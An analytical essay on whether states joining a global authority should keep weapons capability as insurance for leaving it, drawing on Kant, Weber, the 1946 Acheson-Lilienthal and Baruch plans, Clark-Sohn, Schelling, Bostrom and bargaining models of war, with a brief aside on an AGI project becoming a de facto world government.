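# Should members of a global authority keep the means to leave it? Retained national capability and the case for a monopoly of force

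## What is the disagreement about?

World government is the idea of uniting all humankind under one political authority. The idea is old, but since 1945 one of the main reasons for it has been the fear of catastrophe, above all nuclear war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), modern advocates generally do not want to abolish states altogether. National governments would keep running their own countries, while a common authority would make and enforce rules on matters too dangerous to leave to each country alone, as the American plan of 1946 would have done with atomic energy.

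Suppose a world body of this kind asks a state that has already scrapped its bombs to hand over its last weapons laboratory. The body's charter lets any member withdraw on a year's notice, and the inspectors have behaved well so far. If the state gives up the laboratory, it will have little to resist with if the body turns abusive. If it keeps the laboratory, or even a few engineers and a set of drawings, every other member has to wonder what they are for. The disagreement is about whether the state should keep anything back.

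Immanuel Kant argued in the first article of *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that states have not really made peace if one of them secretly reserves material for a future war. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* connects this rule with his wider test of publicity, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not openly declare the principle behind it. A hidden laboratory fails this test, but it is less clear that a laboratory fails if the government declares it, opens it to inspectors and defends it in public as insurance against tyranny. The serious disagreement is about such openly held reserves.

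### A right to leave and the ability to leave

A right of exit is a legal entitlement to withdraw. The ability to leave is the practical capacity to withdraw even if the authority tries to stop it. A state can have either without the other. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a perpetual and irrevocable alliance of Europe's princes, all of whom would take up arms against any member that broke the treaty or defied the common congress. These princes would have had soldiers but no right to leave. A state that surrenders its last laboratory to a world body whose charter allows withdrawal has the right to leave, but perhaps no means of enforcing it.

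An exit clause in the charter is enough as long as the authority obeys the charter. A member needs its own means to leave if the authority refuses to let it go, and a cautious government plans for that case. But a national laboratory that would help a member leave a tyranny would also help it leave a decent authority, or threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote.

A recent proposal on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has the same gap. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build AGI might effectively become a world government if AI then improved fast enough to give the project an overwhelming lead. Forethought therefore sees advantages in a coalition of democracies running the project under an interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate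 after some years. Members would have a right to renegotiate, but in Forethought's own scenario the project might by then be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and a dissatisfied member could hardly enforce that right. As a safeguard, Forethought proposes that several governments share control of the project, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. This gives members a voice within the project, but it works only while enough of them stay honest.

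### Two dangers that pull apart

The authority worries that a member will misuse the capabilities it kept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a biological technology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. In a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he concludes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of such vulnerabilities. He adds that the strength of this reason for them depends on how likely it is that the world is so vulnerable, and then discusses the drawbacks.

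The member worries that the authority will become a tyranny that nobody can leave. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent, which strengthens his case. However, the calculation holds the yearly risk constant and counts a dictatorship that collapses within a year the same as one that lasts forever.

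The same arithmetic works for the authority. Let *n* members each keep a dangerous capability, and let each have an independent chance *q* of misusing it in any year. The chance of at least one misuse in *T* years is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nT*).

If each of ten members has a yearly chance of one in a thousand, the risk over a century is again about 63 percent. Nobody knows the true value of either yearly risk, but the formula shows that every additional member that keeps a laboratory raises the risk of misuse. The laboratory lowers the risk of tyranny only if it would deter or defeat a tyrant, which is a factual question whose answer the member cannot assume. The probabilities alone would not settle the matter, because people also disagree about whether a pandemic that kills billions is worse than a permanent despotism.

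### Terms for weapons that do not yet exist

Much of the dispute concerns capabilities short of a finished weapon, and most of the terms for them come from nuclear politics. *Latency* is the ability to produce fairly quickly a weapon or technology that one does not have. New Books Network's *Matthew Fuhrmann, "Influence without Arms"* gives the examples of Brazil, Germany and Japan, which have the technology to build nuclear bombs and choose not to. Latency is fairly common. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 10 states that had obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that had at some time had a latent capacity.

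*Hedging* is keeping latency on purpose, as a precaution against a change of circumstances. A government hedges if it runs an enrichment plant at a loss because it doubts that its ally will always protect it. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite explains why the dozens of nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s never appeared, and he includes hedging among the courses that states took instead of arming. Hedging differs from latency only in the government's purpose, which inspectors cannot see. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry may be hedging or may simply want electricity.

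*Breakout* is the move from latency to possession in breach of an agreement, or after leaving it. The state with the laboratory would break out if it withdrew from the world body, locked out the inspectors and built a bomb. Its *breakout time* is the time from the decision to a usable capability, say four months. *Response time* is how long others need to detect the breakout and stop it. If inspectors take one month to raise the alarm and the authority takes two more to act, the response time is three months, and the authority stops the breakout a month before the bomb is ready. If the breakout time were only two months, the state would have its bomb before the authority could stop it.

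A short breakout time thus makes a reserve more useful to its owner, but it also alarms everyone else more and puts pressure on them to act before they are sure. *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a research question from the US Air Force's Air University, describes their choice under present law as one between unlawful pre-emption and strategic failure.

A *preventive attack* is meant to destroy a capability before it is complete, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), which summarizes a talk by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, says that states actively pursuing nuclear weapons risk such an attack, while restrained latent states tend to gain diplomatically. How much protection latency gives is disputed, and even Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* presents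 it as a path to security with many obstacles.

### Why a global monopoly of force differs from a national one

The authority's side can point to how states already work. Inside most countries private armies are illegal, and few people think that a province needs its own missiles to stay free. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a body of people that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of physical force within a particular territory. Other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits.

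Weber's monopoly is over the right to use force, so the state need not own every weapon. Hunters and security guards, for example, carry guns under licence. Similarly, a global authority could have a Weberian monopoly over members that kept armies, provided they used them only with its permission. Many people want a stricter monopoly over weapons of mass destruction, in which nobody else holds such a weapon or the means to produce it quickly. They argue that a licensing system has failed completely once a single licence-holder has killed millions.

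Weber also stressed territory, and here the comparison with a national state begins to fail. A state's monopoly of force stops at its border, and the states beyond it have forces of their own. They can take in exiles and help a region that breaks away. In 1971 India sheltered millions of refugees from East Pakistan and then sent in its army, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. A province of an ordinary country can risk disarming partly because such outside help is possible. Under an authority that covers the whole world, a seceding member could call on no outside army, and its dissidents would have, in Somin's words, "nowhere else to go".

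This argument has full force only against an authority that every state has joined and that controls almost everything. If some states stay out, people can still flee to them. An authority with power over a single class of weapon might leave its members with enough ordinary troops to make occupation difficult. A member that does leave can also shelter exiles from other states and set an example for the remaining members. An abusive authority would therefore lose more than one member's territory if a state left, and so would a good authority if that state took a dangerous laboratory with it.

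The fear of a single world state is much older than nuclear weapons. Kant wrote that laws lose their vigour as the range of government grows, and that a universal monarchy would end in "a soulless despotism" and then in anarchy. Scholars dispute what he was objecting to. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposing only the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein takes the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that how a state was formed does not determine how its rulers govern, and that Kant thought even a voluntary and republican world state dangerous. On Fang's reading, Kant gives two causes of the danger. Citizens would lose interest in decisions taken so far from their own lives, and rulers would no longer need to leave their subjects free. Rulers who face rival states need wealth to be strong, and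 they must allow some freedom at home to get it, but a world state would have no rivals.

The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion from the record of the twentieth century. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted at Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. War destroyed Hitler's, while Stalin's and Mao's softened under their successors. To last, he argued, such a regime must control the succession. But as long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma. At Econlib (2008) he quoted his own estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called it a guess and said that he had never lost a night's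 sleep over the scenario. His reasoning about succession deserves more weight than the estimate, although that reasoning rests on only a few regimes.

### From a total monopoly to fully armed members

Albert Einstein was near the end of the range that favours a monopoly of force. In 1946 he called for a world government with a clear constitution, approved by the nations, that would have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". He would presumably have told the state to hand over its laboratory. But the word "offensive" suggests that members could keep purely defensive arms, provided these can be reliably distinguished from offensive ones.

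Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, expects a world state to emerge eventually, and defines it in Weber's terms as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks it would need a procedure for making binding decisions and the capacity to enforce a collective response to threats, but would not have to abolish national armies or create a single UN army. A member state could keep its soldiers, and with them some practical ability to leave, but it would lose the right to use them on its own decision.

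Thomas Pogge proposes dividing final authority itself. Central bodies with powers of enforcement would have the last word in some areas and states in others, so nobody would hold ultimate power over everything. This might ease the fear of tyranny without arming anyone, but it would depend on the central bodies staying within their areas. Somin points out that in the United States, Canada and Australia, central power has tended to grow, especially in crises.

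Daniel Deudney once argued that nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable as individuals in a Hobbesian state of nature, and Wendt drew on this argument. Deudney now rejects a top-down world state as impractical. He proposes a republican and federal order in which states accept mutual restraints and obligations, with no ruler above them.

At the far end, Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, preferred a system of sovereign states to any world government. He expected such a government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states' freedom, much as domestic governments do. In the system he preferred, states keep their laboratories and bombs, and there is no authority to leave. Somin is nearly as sceptical of central power, but he thinks agreements among a few major powers can deal with most global problems. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced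 the pollution that damages the ozone layer. Ozone damage builds up over years, so the other parties had time to notice cheating and put things right, but they might have no time if a state cheated by keeping a weapon that needs only one use.

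## Why would a global authority want a monopoly?

A global authority that must prevent even the first use of a weapon capable of killing millions has a reason to want few holders of that weapon and, in the extreme case, only one.

### From many holders to a single owner

Suppose ten states each hold such a weapon, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of misusing it in any year, whether through attack, accident or theft. By the earlier formula for independent risks, the chance of at least one misuse in fifty years is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. With five holders it would be 71 percent, and with one holder 22 percent. Making one of the ten states perfectly safe would reduce the risk only to about 90 percent.

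Both the 0.5 percent and the independence are assumptions, and the nuclear record gives some reason to doubt them. By a rough count, nuclear-armed states have held the bomb for about 500 state-years, the same exposure as in the example, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. If the assumptions held, there would have been only an 8 percent chance of that. The economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, credits a taboo on nuclear use and mutual deterrence. He counts some eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. If deterrence works, a second holder makes the first more careful, and the risks do not simply add up. However, deterrence does little against an accident or an attacker whom nobody can identify.

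Reducing the number of finished weapons is not enough if other states could build their own within weeks. The authority must also watch the activities that lead to a weapon, and the case for a monopoly then depends on how far inspectors can be trusted to detect them. The classic treatment of this problem is the report of a committee that the US government set up in January 1946 to plan the control of atomic energy, under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's main technical adviser and wrote most of the report, which appeared that March.

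*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security under a treaty that let nations run reactors for power but forbade them to put the plutonium into bombs. The same reactor serves both purposes, so inspectors would have to find a small diversion of plutonium within a large legal industry. The ban would even encourage evasion, because each nation would suspect that its rivals were already cheating.

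The committee's solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium or run a plutonium-producing reactor, a national mine is illegal whatever its owner plans to do with the ore, and inspectors need only find it. The committee thought this much easier than proving that somebody was misusing a lawful mine. It added that a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

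Ownership would also help the authority keep up technically. A body that only policed others would soon fall behind them and fail to recognise new dangers. The committee therefore wanted the authority to do its own development work, including research on atomic explosives. As a result, the authority would have known more than anyone else about how to wage atomic war.

Later experience supports the worry about inspection more than the proposed remedy of international ownership. As Summerscales recounts, India and Pakistan were among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons. But by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more plentiful than the committee believed, so owning all the mines was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to oversee the world's nuclear industry and never came to own it. The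 argument for ownership therefore holds only if there is some scarce material or conspicuous plant that an authority can take over.

### A monopoly with a fallback for its members

Under the 1946 plan, an Atomic Development Authority would have owned the uranium and thorium mines, the plants that separate bomb-grade uranium and the reactors that produce plutonium. Nations would have kept, under licence, most research and the reactors that the committee judged safer. They would also have kept their ordinary armies, since the plan dealt only with atomic energy.

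The authority's plants had to be located in some country, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against a great power that wanted to seize a nearby plant. The report therefore recommended that the charter provide for spreading plants and stockpiles across countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one nation seized the facilities on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would raise an immediate alarm, and the report estimated that the nation would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

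If the authority runs separation plants in four countries and one country expels the international staff in January, the other three will learn of it within days. They can take over their own plants by February, so the first country gains perhaps a few weeks. A country that knows this in advance has less reason to expel the staff.

The authority had a complete legal monopoly, but in a crisis the host governments would have gained physical possession. The committee intended this as protection against both an aggressor and the "complete or partial collapse" of the United Nations or of the authority. A state could join without relying for its survival on the new institution lasting forever, because the means of rebuilding a deterrent stood inside its borders. This fallback made a monopoly easier to accept, but the monopoly would last only as long as the hosts respected it, and a host with faster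 engineers might be the first to rebuild a deterrent after a collapse.

The arrangement gave members a poor way to leave. A country without plants would have had nothing to seize. The committee treated any seizure as a sign of warlike intent, so a host that seized its plants because the authority had become abusive would have looked the same as one preparing for war.

The fallback was also unequal at the start. All the important American plants were in the United States and would stay there while the authority set itself up. In its chapter on the transition, the committee reassured readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down in those years. Soviet leaders must have found the same facts less reassuring. The committee expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years in any case.

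### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and elder statesman, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before taking it to the United Nations in June 1946. Summerscales describes the main changes: Baruch added sanctions against violators, no state could veto the sanctions or the inspections, and the United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the system of control was in place.

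Removing the veto followed from the logic of a monopoly. The permanent members of the Security Council can block any enforcement action, so under the ordinary rules a great power could have blocked any lawful punishment for building a bomb. But a veto also gives a member legal protection against an authority that has turned hostile. The Soviet government thought the Americans already had an unfair advantage in the Council, and it disliked the idea of Western inspectors on its territory. Under Baruch's terms, it would have lost its power to block the authority while its main rival still had the bomb.

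Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal that reversed the order. States would first destroy all nuclear weapons and then set up international control. The Americans refused because, without verification, any country could keep working on a bomb in secret, as the Soviet Union was already doing with information from spies at Los Alamos. Each government proposed a sequence in which it would give up its own fallback last. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the inspections worked, and the Soviets would have kept their country closed until the bombs were gone. The negotiations ended in stalemate, and the UN commission that conducted them dissolved in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

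Under either proposal, members would have kept their conventional forces. Under Baruch's, a state that expelled the authority would have faced punishment it could not veto. That threat probably would not have restrained the Soviet Union, which had the largest army in Europe, because enforcing the rules against it would have meant a major war.

### A force that no state could challenge

By the mid-1950s three countries had finished bombs, so owning the mines could no longer guarantee a monopoly. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn's argument that inspectors can control future production, but "you can't inspect the past". A government might have hidden some bombs before the inspectors arrived. He therefore wanted a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance them. The Wilson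 Center traces the idea of a nuclear-armed international police force to 1944, before the first atomic bomb, when James Conant, the president of Harvard, took it up.

Sohn and the lawyer Grenville Clark worked out a full scheme in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that they proposed amending the UN Charter so that the peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council. Over ten years all nations would abolish their military forces, and a World Peace Force would be the only body with military arms. World courts could try individuals who broke the disarmament laws, including heads of government.

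Members would have kept police for order at home, and a member that tried to leave would have had only those police to face the world's one remaining army. Its leaders might also have faced trial for rebuilding an army. Clark and Sohn looked for safety in the make-up of the force instead. In the 1960 edition, no country could supply more than 3 percent of its personnel. The twelve most populous countries could not host its bases, and their citizens could not hold its top commands. Sohn later suggested basing the force on islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon, and putting a committee of five or seven people in command so that no single general could become a Caesar.

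*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, found little evidence that such a force would work. Nobody had shown that a committee could command it, or that small countries could supply enough people with the right experience. The study also questioned whether soldiers without a homeland would stay loyal. The French Foreign Legion was a poor precedent, since its officers were mostly French and it served one government. Albert Einstein saw the opposite danger in 1932, when France proposed an international police force under the League of Nations. He objected to building it from national units that depended on their own governments, as *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) recounts. An authority that relies on national contingents leaves its members with trained troops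 whom they could recall in a quarrel. Recruiting individuals instead largely removes that danger, but it also removes one of the members' checks on the authority.

The two superpowers briefly came close to endorsing the same end state. In September 1961 the American John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament. Baratta calls the result a complete plan, but it was a statement of principles for later negotiations. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and the safety of citizens, and would supply agreed manpower to a UN peace force. An international disarmament organisation would inspect them, and no state could veto its inspections.

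Even then the two sides disagreed about retained capability. McCloy wanted inspectors to check both the weapons a state destroyed and the forces it still had at each stage. Zorin refused, because the Soviet government considered it espionage to inspect the forces of a country that was still armed. Without such checks, an inspector might watch a hundred missiles being cut up and not know whether ten or a thousand remained.

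The American programme Freedom from War, published by the State Department in the same month, followed the same pattern in three stages. By the end, states would have forces for internal order and the United Nations would have a peace force that no state could challenge. The United States proposed a treaty outline on this basis in 1962. The 1965 study of that outline found that even the remaining national forces would have been monitored. Governments would have had to announce large troop movements in advance, and observers would have been stationed at ports, railway centres and air bases.

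Some readers of *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* suggested a compromise in which states would keep their arms factories and patents but use them only as agents of the world body. The study rejects this because a state could then cripple the force by withholding what it needed. Such a state would have a disabling power, the ability to block the authority's capability without an army of its own. The study's reasoning is sound if the force must be beyond any challenge, but that is a demanding requirement, since it rules out passive checks as well as armed ones.

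A member could hardly have left such a system against the authority's will. The member's internal forces might have made an occupation unpleasant, but they could not have defeated the peace force. Not everyone who favoured disarmament wanted such a force. *Postdisarmament International Law* reports the view of a Dr. Bogdanov, who argued on Marxist lines that people would become less warlike in a disarmed world and would need no supranational authority. Disarming without such an authority removes the danger of tyranny from the centre, but it leaves nobody to act if a state decides to rearm.

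The 1961 plans were never tested that way. Baratta blames their failure on national insecurity and on the crises that followed, beginning with the Cuban missile crisis.

### What happens when a disarmed state rearms?

Schelling argued in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962) that even if such plans succeeded, deterrence would not disappear along with the weapons, because nations could make them again. He developed the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). When war broke out in Europe in 1939, the United States had hardly any of the munitions it later acquired. That delayed its participation in the war but did not prevent it.

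Schelling reasoned that in a world without nuclear weapons, the side that could rebuild a small arsenal first might expect to dominate the other. If one country needs three months and its rival needs five, the rival would lose a race to rebuild. It therefore has a strong reason to wreck the faster country's facilities in the first weeks, perhaps with ordinary explosives or saboteurs. The danger of a first strike would remain after disarmament, with laboratories as the targets instead of missile bases.

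In 2009, Schelling added that a government could hide the plutonium for a bomb in a freezer or at the bottom of a well. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower would make success doubtful. In what he called "a nervous world", responsible governments would assume that others had hidden plutonium, and every crisis would set off preparations to rebuild bombs.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, expects a disarmed world to be more stable in a crisis than Schelling does. This view has some merit, since leaders who have weeks to respond can check a report and talk to their opponents, while leaders facing missiles may have minutes. Schelling himself mentions one way to slow the race, in which all sides would agree to rebuild small deterrent forces under the inspection system already in place. Other proposals for "virtual arsenals" would have states deliberately keep the means to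 rebuild. But extra time helps only if no one can gain a decisive lead by moving early, and that depends on how similar the countries' breakout times are.

A strong international force could try to stop any state that starts to rearm, but Schelling warned in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) against expecting much success in finding an ideal strategy for such a force. The options he described were to invade the state, bomb its industry, threaten nuclear punishment or carry out limited nuclear strikes. Surrounding the country would work only if a blockade could cut off something essential, because a state can rearm inside its own borders.

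None of these is attractive against a large industrial country. Schelling doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons against a government that had only renounced the agreement and reopened its factories. The government would not yet have attacked anyone, and the strike would kill millions of its citizens. A threat to invade with a large force would be more believable, but an invasion would take time, which the government could use to finish a weapon. The threat is therefore weakest early on, when carrying it out would do the least harm.

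Stationing the force inside the industrial countries would shorten its response time. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* credits Schelling with this idea and finds it much more practical than Sohn's plan to base the force on islands. Troops outside a weapons laboratory can close it in an afternoon, but they can also close the parliament. An island garrison is less threatening to members, but it may arrive too late to stop a breakout. Any force strong enough to stop a large country from rearming is also strong enough to stop it from leaving the authority.

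Schelling wrote that an international force stronger than any combination of national forces implies some form of world government, or is one. He did not think "disarmament" was an honest name for such an arrangement.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known modern version of the case for central control is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious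 crimes, no body can reliably solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation if they could.

The argument from the number of holders also applies on a much larger scale. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying it in a given year, there would be about eight attempts a year. Deterrence would help little, because some attackers would not care whether they survived.

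Bostrom considers two remedies separately. Very effective preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups, while strong global governance would restrain states and ensure that each policed its own people. Preventive policing does not in itself require a central monopoly of force. A country could monitor its biological laboratories closely and still have an army that protected its independence. The case for disarming states is stronger in another of his scenarios, where two powers each have a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. Even there, inspection might be enough if the weapon took long to build and left clear traces.

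The main objection to a monopoly is that it concentrates power. Bostrom acknowledges that the same surveillance and enforcement could serve a despot, and could make the despot very hard to remove. This need not defeat the argument if we count only the risk of at least one catastrophic use. In the example of the ten states, that risk would be higher under a single authority only if the authority's yearly chance of misuse exceeded 4.9 percent, nearly ten times that of any one state.

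But an authority can rule through sole possession of a weapon without ever using it. The count of misuses therefore leaves out the risk that the authority becomes a dictatorship, which is about 40 percent over the same fifty years at Somin's illustrative rate of 1 percent a year. A dictatorship also might not keep the peace that justified the monopoly. Schelling expected that if the ruling force were powerful and despotic enough, some people would start plotting civil war, and they would have a strong reason to hide weapons from its inspectors.

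## How would retained capability protect the right to leave?

A government that joins a global authority presumably expects it to behave well, but may still want to keep some means of leaving, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The argument for keeping such means starts from the premise that promises between parties of very unequal strength are weak.

### A promise that weakens after disarmament

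Suppose the authority sincerely promises that any member may leave on a year's notice. While the member has an army, the authority has two reasons to keep its promise, because it gave its word and because breaking it could mean a war. After the member disarms, only the first reason remains. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states may be unable to commit themselves to an agreement when they could later gain by breaking it and nobody stands above them to enforce it. A global authority would stand above its members, but nobody would stand above the authority to enforce its promise to let them leave.

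The theory grew out of a puzzle about why wars happen at all. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Powell shows that they may still fight if power is about to shift between them. The rising side would like to promise moderation, but both know that it will be able to demand more later. In his simplest version, the declining side prefers to fight now, provided it cares enough about the future, if

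Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the coming fall in its chance of victory and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war destroys a fifth, any fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A member whose chance against the centre would drop from 40 percent to 10 percent on disarming would therefore do better to fight at once than to disarm and accept the centre's later terms. A state that has not yet joined has an easier course, which the model leaves out: it can stay outside. The practical danger is thus less that states will go to war over disarmament than that they will refuse to join.

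Conceding the thing being bargained over can itself shift bargaining power. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wished to avoid war. Giving up its last weapons laboratory might likewise weaken a state in every later negotiation.

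Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which territory changes hands in small steps and each step alters the odds of victory only slightly. The two sides never fight, but the side giving up territory never gets better terms than it could have expected from a war at that moment. Gradual disarmament might likewise avoid a breakdown but still leave the member much weaker.

The closest real parallel is a government that promises self-rule to a rebellious region. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, examined 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Those that began with coups or popular revolutions lasted a median of 2.1 years, and he estimates a median of 9 years for the rest. The longer wars included those in which a minority at the edge of a country fought state-backed settlers over land.

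Fearon explains these long wars with a model in which a temporarily weak government offers autonomy. The rebels expect the government to take the autonomy back when it recovers, so they keep fighting even though both sides would gain from a settlement. The problem is worse if the government has a lasting interest in the region, as it does when settlers keep pressing for land. This fits the insurance argument well, but it is not an independent test, because Fearon looked for patterns first and built the model to explain them. He says he should have set some cases aside to check the results.

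### Leaving and complaining

A reserve can also be useful to a member that stays. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, distinguishes leaving a disappointing organisation (exit) from staying and complaining in the hope of improving it (voice). A believable threat of exit can make voice more effective. Suppose nine of ten members are about to adopt an inspection rule that would badly hurt the tenth. If the tenth could really leave, the others have a reason to soften the rule first.

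Hirschman's history of European states gives some support to this idea. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, rulers on the Continent worked hard to stop territories from breaking away, but the commerce they encouraged created wealth in money, bills of exchange and ships, which owners could move abroad. Hirschman treats the possible flight of this wealth as a restraint on the state. Under a worldwide authority, owners would have no other country to move their wealth to, so the authority's members would need another restraint on it.

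Hirschman also shows that exit can be too easy. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band, and bands could form and vanish within months. He argues that where people settle disputes by leaving, voice remains limited and no large political body emerges. In the long run, such societies could not compete with centralised ones that people could not leave. A global authority whose members could all leave without losing anything might never become strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

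A threat to leave also influences the others only if they would miss the member. Hirschman suspects that when a quarrel splits a band, those who remain are probably just glad to see the losers go. A member that matters greatly to the authority will therefore have more influence within it, but the authority will also have more to gain from holding that member by force.

### When would the centre use force?

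A small model makes this trade-off clearer. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let keeping the member be worth *V* to the centre, let fighting cost the centre *C*, and let *w* be the chance that the member escapes anyway. The centre keeps the member with probability 1 − *w*, so it gains from coercion only if

(1 − *w*)*V* > *C*.

The left side is what the centre can expect to win. The member is safe if its chance of escape, *w*, is at least 1 − *C*/*V*. With *V* = 100 and *C* = 40, *w* must be at least 0.6 to deter the centre.

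A member with a much smaller chance of escape can still be safe if it can inflict heavy losses on the centre. If *w* is only 0.3, the centre can expect to win 70, so losses of 75 would deter it from starting a war, even though it would probably win. Slovenia's local forces may have protected its departure from Yugoslavia in 1991 partly by increasing the losses Yugoslavia would suffer in trying to hold it.

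The protection shrinks as enforcement becomes easier. If the centre could subdue a member by cutting off its electricity and payments, without sending troops, *C* might fall to 5. The member would then need a 95 percent chance of escape. A reserve that was ample when the member joined could become almost useless even if it stayed intact.

The value of keeping a member may also depend on which capabilities it has retained. Suppose a member starts with *w* = 0.3, *V* = 100 and *C* = 40, so the centre would gain 30 from coercion. The member then acquires a dangerous laboratory, which raises its chance of escape to 0.4 and the cost of fighting to 60. But the centre fears what would happen if the laboratory left with the member, so *V* rises to 200. The centre's gain from coercion is now 0.6 × 200 − 60 = 60, twice what it was. Anti-tank weapons and trained reservists would also raise the cost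 of coercion, but would give the centre much less reason to fear the member's departure.

The model assumes that the member will fight, but the centre may doubt this. Suppose the member values freedom at 100 and has a 0.3 chance of escaping if it resists. Its expected gain from resisting is 30, so resistance makes sense if its losses from the fight would be 20 but not if they would be 50. Fearon suggests one reason why a small state or group might resist even when it expects to lose more than it gains: it may want a reputation for being hard to subjugate. He mentions the Finns and the Chechens as possible examples. A member with that reputation needs fewer weapons to deter the centre, but it may have to fight a terrible war to earn it.

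The centre must also have a fair idea of *w* and *C*. A member cannot simply announce that it would resist fiercely, because a weak member would announce the same thing. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it is burdensome enough to make a less determined state hesitate, and he lists building weapons and mobilising troops among the usual ones. Some strengths are still hard to show. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 per cent chance if it attacked at once. If the Japanese had explained how they hoped to win, they would have made victory less likely. Similarly, a member's plan for resistance cannot deter the centre while it is secret, and it may stop working once the centre has read it.

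Finally, the centre's leaders may weigh the losses from fighting differently from the centre as a whole. Powell describes a faction that may prefer war even when a settlement would be better for its country, because the faction is more likely to keep power if the country fights and wins than if it settles. Leaders who expected to lose office if a member left might likewise use force to keep something worth 70 even if the centre lost 75 by fighting, especially if other people would be the ones killed. This is a problem for the insurance argument, because an abusive authority is more likely than a decent one to have such leaders.

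### What is the insurance worth?

A member's expected benefit from a reserve is the chance that the authority becomes abusive, times the loss that abuse would cause the member, times the increase in the member's chance of leaving safely. If a member estimates the chance of abuse at 10 percent and the loss at 100, and a reserve would raise its chance of leaving safely by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5.

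One drawback of keeping the reserve is that it may provoke an attack. If the chance of that is 5 percent and the member would lose 60 in an attack, the expected loss is 3, which reduces the reserve's benefit from 5 to 2. If cheaper enforcement cut the improvement in safe exit from 50 points to 20, the reserve would be worth only 2, less than the expected loss.

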